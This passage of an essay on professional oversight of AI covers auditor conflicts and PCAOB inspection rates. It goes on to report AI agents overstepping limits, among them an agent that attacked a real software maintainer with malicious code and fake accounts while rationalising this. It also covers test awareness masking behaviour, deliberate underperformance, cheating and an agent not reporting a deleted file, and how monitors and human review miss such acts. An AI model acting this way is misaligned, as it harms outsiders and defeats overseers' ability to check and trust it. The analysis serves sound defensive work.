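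Professionals also work in far more places than an AI regulator could. In 2025 PCAOB staff inspected more than 200 audit firms and reviewed parts of over 880 audits, according to *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, a 2026 speech by PCAOB board member George Botic. Professional rules can also apply across borders without government help. RSM requires its member firms to follow the IESBA Code as a minimum, including in countries that have not adopted NOCLAR.

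Professional discipline also already exists, although the bodies have not yet published a case about bad work done with AI for a client. Botic recalled a 1933 Senate hearing at which Arthur Carter, the head of a large accounting firm, proposed that independent accountants audit public companies. When a senator asked who would audit the auditors, Carter replied, "our conscience". Botic thinks history has shown that conscience is not always enough, and he said that auditors were no longer guided by it alone once Congress created the PCAOB in 2002.

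Supporters can also argue that existing professional duties apply to new technology immediately. When a company connects an AI agent to its ledger, its auditor already has a duty to understand how the figures are produced. This is a better argument than the claim that professions move faster than legislatures, which is only partly true. NOCLAR took six years and two drafts, and guidance is quicker but doesn't bind anyone.

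### Clients choose and pay their auditors

Auditors work for investors, but managers largely choose them. Coffee thinks this is the deepest problem, because managers may want an auditor who defers to them. By 2015 the chief executives of large American companies received about 60% of their pay in shares and options, so they had good reason to prefer an auditor who would help keep the share price up. Auditors may also hope for a job with the client. The UK competition authority found that two-thirds of finance chiefs at large companies had once worked for one of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC).

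Legislators have tried to remove the worst conflicts of interest. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling nine kinds of service to audit clients, including the design of financial information systems. The EU limits fees for permitted non-audit services to 70% of the audit fee. These rules stop an auditor from using a cheap audit to sell a client an expensive AI system, but they don't make the client want a tougher audit.

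Coffee therefore proposes that regulators grade auditors on a compulsory curve, and that holders of perhaps 10% of a company's shares should be able to put a replacement auditor to a vote. This could work for AI that threatens profits. It would do less for someone wrongly refused cover by an insurer's model, who probably owns no shares in the insurer. For such harms, a regulator would need to choose the checker, or at least be able to reject the company's choice.

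Heavier penalties are another option, but Cunningham points out that they can make professionals refuse useful work. Auditors have long resisted any commitment to look for fraud, because they could then be sued for missing it. They might resist AI checks for the same reason. Cunningham suggests also rewarding gatekeepers who do the job well, such as an auditor who catches a serious fault.

### Four firms that also sell AI

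The Big Four audited 97% of the UK's 350 largest listed companies in 2018. About 70% of their combined revenue came from work other than auditing in 2017, up from as little as 40% after the 2002 Act. Much of that work is for companies they do not audit, so the rules on audit clients don't apply to it.

This leaves some companies with very little choice of auditor. Suppose one of the four firms installs a bank's AI agents and another advises on its loan model. Neither could easily become the bank's auditor, and one of the other two already is, so the bank has only one firm it could easily switch to. A regulator may also hesitate to close one of the four because only three would remain, which makes the threat of losing a licence less credible for the firms that matter most.

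Smaller firms and specialist evaluators could take some of the work, but private equity investors are buying into many of the smaller firms. By Botic's count, 12 of the 25 largest American accounting firms had taken private equity money by January 2026, up from none in 2020. That money can pay for better technology and specialists, but the investors typically want to sell within three to seven years. Botic worries that the pressure for quick returns will lower the quality of audits.

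### Developers outside the professions

The professions can still influence companies that use AI, even though most of the people who build frontier models are engineers and researchers who belong to none of these bodies. A bank needs an auditor to sign its accounts, so the auditor's power to refuse doesn't depend on whether the bank's programmers are accountants.

It matters much more for the developers themselves. A developer can train and release a model without involving an accountant, an actuary or an insurer. Its auditor will mainly examine its revenue and spending. In Kraakman's terms, the developer can take the step that creates the danger without the gatekeeper's cooperation.

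A law can create that need without relying on a profession. Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual audit, but the auditors need no licence. Eckstein and Shapira give reason to worry about this, arguing that the outside advisers who check companies' compliance with the law are rarely held to account when they fail.

### Checkers who use the same model

Professionals who all rely on the same AI offer less protection than their number suggests. Suppose 5,000 companies have the same fault in their payment agents, and each company has two checkers who each miss it 10% of the time. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, both will miss the fault at about 50 companies. If both ask the same model and accept its answer, they could miss it at about 500.

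Firms could reduce this risk by using different models, or by checking a random sample without AI. A regulator could ask firms which models they use, so it would at least know how many audits depend on each one. None of this is difficult, but a firm that has already paid for a good model has little incentive to buy a less capable one as well.

Human judgement may also become less independent. Botic expects AI to take over much of the work through which junior auditors learn. If they learn what a normal ledger looks like from the same model they are meant to check, their review may add little.

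### What happened in financial auditing

Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, is the best-known test of the theory. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a global reputation to protect, so it should have refused to approve misleading accounts. But Enron paid it more for other services than for the audit. Andersen collapsed soon afterwards, the most severe penalty a firm can face for failing as a gatekeeper. That came too late to help Enron's investors, and the risk of it had not been enough to make the audit team reject the accounts.

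Coffee describes a 2017 study by Lisic, Myers, Pawlewicz and Seidel that examined how audit quality related to the share of revenue that audit firms earned from consulting, before and after the 2002 Act. Before the Act, firms with a higher share did worse audits, and investors trusted them less. Afterwards, the study found no statistically significant link between consulting share and either audit quality or investor trust. This fits the view that the Act's ban on selling certain services to audit clients worked. But the Act also brought in inspections and other reforms at about the same time, so the comparison can't show which of them made the difference. The absence of a significant link also doesn't prove that the conflict of interest has gone.

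Inspections provide more recent evidence. The PCAOB counts an audit as deficient in its most serious category, Part I.A, if the auditor did not have enough evidence to support the opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
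| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

Inspectors choose most of these audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rates are probably higher than for audits in general. A deficient audit also does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte.

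Even so, results outside the Big Four are discouraging for a plan that depends on large numbers of firms. In 2024 inspectors found problems in 39% of all the audits they examined, and in about half of those at eight mid-sized firms (Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025)). In 2025 they faulted 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they selected (Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)). AI would be harder to audit than financial accounts, which have detailed standards and long-established training.

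The Big Four's combined rate looks much better, falling from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the same four firms' rate had risen from 12% in 2020 to 26% by 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Audits may have become much worse and then much better within five years, or the inspectors may have changed how thoroughly they inspected.

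George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, suspects the second explanation for the latest fall. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the trend since 2022 would have produced a rate of about 17% in 2025. He puts the odds that chance explains the drop from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. He had an AI model calculate this figure, then checked it himself. The SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Kramer thinks the new board may have removed some of the inspectors' findings after the firms objected, though he admits this is speculation.

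If he is right, oversight by many professionals can still weaken all at once, because they answer to the same regulator. Spreading the work across countries would give some protection, since a change of policy in Washington does not alter how the FRC inspects British firms. It would help less with AI developers based in the United States, whose auditors would mostly be American.

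## Where the rules fall short for frontier AI systems

Accountants, actuaries and treasurers already use products built on frontier models, but their professional bodies mostly wrote the rules with simpler tools in mind. They assumed that AI fails by making mistakes, that tests show how a tool will behave in use, that one model can check another, that a person can review the output, and that any harm stays within a client's accounts or an insurer's policies. Evidence from 2026 weakens all five assumptions, some much more than others. In fairness, the bodies never set out to control the most capable models, and several of their ordinary controls still work on them.

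### Failures that aren't mistakes

The FRC's five kinds of deficient output, from hallucinations to inconsistencies, are all ways for a tool to do its job badly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models, has broader concerns. Its *Technical primer* (2026) lists three things monitoring can detect: mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.

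AISI encountered the last two in its own tests in July 2026, when it asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, targeted the real maintainer of a software project, who had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

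AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to its technical paper, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the tasks wrongly, so that they had no apparent solution, and had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people. But an office could easily make similar mistakes. A finance team might ask an agent to reconcile an account by midnight without noticing that a bank statement is missing, and few people would think to tell the agent not to forge one.

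In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They gave the model up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

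The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. They catalogued 15 invalid arguments of this kind across the models they tested, and all of them supported letting the model carry on. They suspect that training favoured models that finish their tasks, but they lacked the information to confirm this.

An accountant who checks an AI agent's work needs to know that its errors can be one-sided. Suppose an agent has to explain 40 small differences between a ledger and a bank statement. If its mistakes are random, it will probably miss some real problems and flag some false ones. If it is biased towards finishing the task, it may find an innocent explanation for all 40. Auditors already look for one-sided judgements in managers' estimates and plan for fraud as well as error, so they could apply the same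 suspicion to software.

The FRC's list suits a tool that only summarises board minutes, because such a tool can't create fake accounts, but it suits an agent less well. The FRC says an AI tool may include connectors to email and transaction systems, but treats their failure as a performance problem. CCAB's draft does cover agents that exceed their authority. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity challenges, so the rates of misbehaviour they found may not apply to bookkeeping agents.

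Authority limits carry over well to frontier AI systems because they work whatever the reason for the misbehaviour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that enforced permissions can prevent some harmful actions without anyone having to identify every dangerous behaviour. An agent that has no access to the company's bank account can't pay a false invoice, whether it is confused or cheating. UK AISI came to rely more on such limits itself. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the test design.

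### Tests that a model can recognise

The FRC's trade-off between testing and review works only if a tool behaves the same way on live work as it did in tests. In AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as intended (UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)).

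Awareness of being tested does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, so Anthropic looked for signs inside its models that this awareness had influenced a choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

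Older experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes a model look safer than it is. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it.

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent exceeds its permissions in 5% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. A firm gives it 300 test tasks, and it suspects a test in 96% of them. Only the other 12 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and there is a 54% chance that it stays within its permissions in all 12. If it does, the firm would see no violations and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the agent exceeds its permissions less than 1% of the time, although the true rate on live work could be 5%.

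Test awareness also makes it hard to tell whether newer models are safer. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, several times each, and measured how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected they were being tested for alignment far more often than Mythos 5. The researchers could not say how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

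A model can also mistake real work for a test. OpenAI has reported that 0.76% of the internal traffic it examined showed signs of a model believing it was in a simulation. At that rate, an agent that handled 10,000 payments a month might treat 76 of them as simulated. The rate in OpenAI's coding work may not carry over to payments, but a company should at least ask what its agent would do differently if it thought the money was not real.

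Most of the professional texts concern tests of competence, which are more trustworthy. When a firm checks whether a tool can find break clauses in old leases, there is little reason to expect the model to read them differently because it detects a test. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities, but this would usually lead an audit firm to reject a good tool, which is a much less serious mistake than trusting a bad one.

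A firm needs evidence from real use to learn how an agent behaves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release remains necessary but that control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live data, incident handling and repeated authorisation. The FRC already suggests limited release, continued monitoring and recertification, which are close equivalents. So firms may not need new methods, but they should be slower to relax their reviews after good test results. Trials on live audits are especially useful because there is no artificial setting for the model to detect.

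Version control also becomes more important. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that even a flawless test before release shows only how a system behaves at that point. A firm that had tested Mythos 5 would have learned little about how Mythos 5.1 behaves, and relying on a test of Mythos 5.1 when using Mythos 5 could be far more dangerous. Where the vendor allows it, the firm should keep using the version it tested until it has tested the next one.

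### Models that check other models

The FRC suggests that one language model could review another's work. It believes that even a model reviewing its own output can provide "meaningful review" if the firm gives it different priorities the second time. AI developers and researchers use a similar method, and AISI describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical.

Using AI to review AI agents can work well. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI reviewers caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task properly. They also caught 71–81% of cases of deliberate underperformance, though the researchers had constructed all of those cases. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks people can usually catch deliberate misbehavior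 by today's AI systems.

Agents may become harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor were weakening in AISI's pre-release tests of models, some faster than they had expected.

A checker can also accept an explanation too readily. Anthropic analysed one of its own earlier incidents, involving Mythos 5, and concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A human supervisor who read a clerk's memo but not the invoices would have the same problem.

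The results depend heavily on which models a firm chooses. The FRC suggests comparing models on their reasoning, expertise, reliability, capacity, skill with tools, customisability and efficiency. It doesn't mention how readily they cheat, although this varies enormously. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

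Models with similar names can differ too. Gray Swan recorded 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so a firm that writes only "Gemini 4" in its certification records omits an important distinction. The FRC notes that cheaper, lighter models may perform comparably on many tasks. Their accuracy may be comparable, but a firm should check separately whether they take more improper shortcuts.

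These percentages don't predict how often an agent would cheat at bookkeeping, because Gray Swan designed its scenarios to reveal cheating, and a model that recognised them as tests might behave better than usual. A tool that follows a fixed workflow has few opportunities to cheat, which is why the FRC's advice works better for a contract summariser than for an agent that plans its own work. Still, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for a firm to treat the two models as substitutes.

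Separation of duties is the natural remedy. The checking model should come from a different developer and work from the original documents, without first seeing the other model's explanation. It should not be able to change the work it checks. Ordinary software should do whatever work it can, such as adding up 500 invoices, because it is fast and a persuasive argument can't change its result.

### What a person can realistically review

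An auditor can check an AI summary of board minutes by reading the minutes, which are fairly short, but an AI agent's working record may be long. In the simulated scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 4.8 reached its limit of one million tokens in 153 of 200 runs. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so one such record could contain 750,000 words and take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

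A reviewer could instead check only the items that an AI monitor flags. But in the study OpenTools describes, the AI reviewers raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real cases they caught. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 833 hours to check those 5,000 flags, including 500 hours on false alarms.

Automation bias may lead human reviewers to approve a reliable tool's work without reading it. Reviewers may also start dismissing a monitor's alerts if most of them are false. Professional bodies don't appear to have measured how strongly either habit affects their members, so the warnings in their guidance give firms little help in deciding how much to rely on a human reviewer.

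The FRC suggests that a tool could display its chain of thought, the written reasoning that led to its answer, so that auditors don't misinterpret the output. This is useful for catching mistakes, such as a wrong interest rate, but less reliable for catching misconduct. When models attacked the maintainer in the recreated incident, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11–57% of runs, depending on the model, so a reviewer looking only for such mentions would have missed the other attacks.

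Asking the agent what it would do may not help either, since Mythos 5 gave the right answer about harm and then attacked anyway. Auditors face a similar problem with managers, whose assurances they already treat as weak evidence unless something else supports them.

Human review was a sensible safeguard for the drafts and summaries that most of the guidance covers. When an agent acts on its own, people should focus on results they can verify from other sources. An accountant who wants to know whether an agent paid the right suppliers will learn more from 50 bank records and signed contracts than from several hours spent reading the agent's reasoning.

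Logs are still a useful control here, provided that the agent can't alter them. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July (UK AISI's *Incident Report*). In three days, a payment agent that made 200 payments of £5,000 a day could send £3 million to the wrong people, so the most serious alerts should stop the agent automatically, without someone having to read them first.

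Before it switches the agent on, a company also has to decide what to log. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start.

### Harm that falls outside the accounts

Auditors concentrate on material misstatements so that they don't waste time on trivial errors. They judge materiality by the effect on the company's accounts, but an AI agent may mainly harm people outside the company. In AISI's incident, the people at risk were a stranger and anyone who used the stranger's software.

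Suppose a retailer makes £200 million a year before tax, and its auditor sets materiality at £10 million. The retailer's AI agent damages a free piece of software that 50,000 other businesses use, costing them an average of £2,000 each, or £100 million in total. If only 1,000 of them can trace the damage to the retailer and win compensation, the retailer pays £2 million. That is well below the £10 million threshold, so the auditor might have no reason to change the audit opinion, though the rules on reporting illegality could apply if the retailer had broken the law.

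Insurance has a similar limit, because an insurer can't lose more than its capital. If an AI system had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing £1 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be £100 million a year. But an insurer with £5 billion of capital would have an expected loss of only £500,000 a year. Even if the actuary calculates the premium perfectly, it may reflect just 0.5% of the expected harm. Solvency rules won't correct this, because they are built around a one-in-200-year loss and this event is 50 times rarer. If a catastrophe destroyed civilisation, there might be no insurers or claimants left.

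Sampling also becomes riskier, because a frontier model with access to critical infrastructure could cause a disaster through a single action that the sample missed.

Materiality is still a reasonable idea. Auditors designed it to help investors, and governments have other ways to protect the public from dangerous products. It also depends on more than the amount of money involved. For example, auditors may treat a small bribe as material because of what it reveals about the company. Similarly, the criteria for an assurance engagement on an AI system could make any action outside the agent's permissions reportable, even if it cost nothing.

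Authority limits protect outsiders as well as the company, since an agent that can't reach other people's systems can't damage them. But a company that sets its own limits may make them too loose to protect outsiders. In the example, the retailer would save only £2 million by preventing £100 million of harm, so it would have no financial reason to spend £5 million on tighter controls. A professional advising it purely on cost would have to recommend against them. Someone acting for the other 50,000 businesses, most likely a legislator or regulator, would need to set minimum limits.
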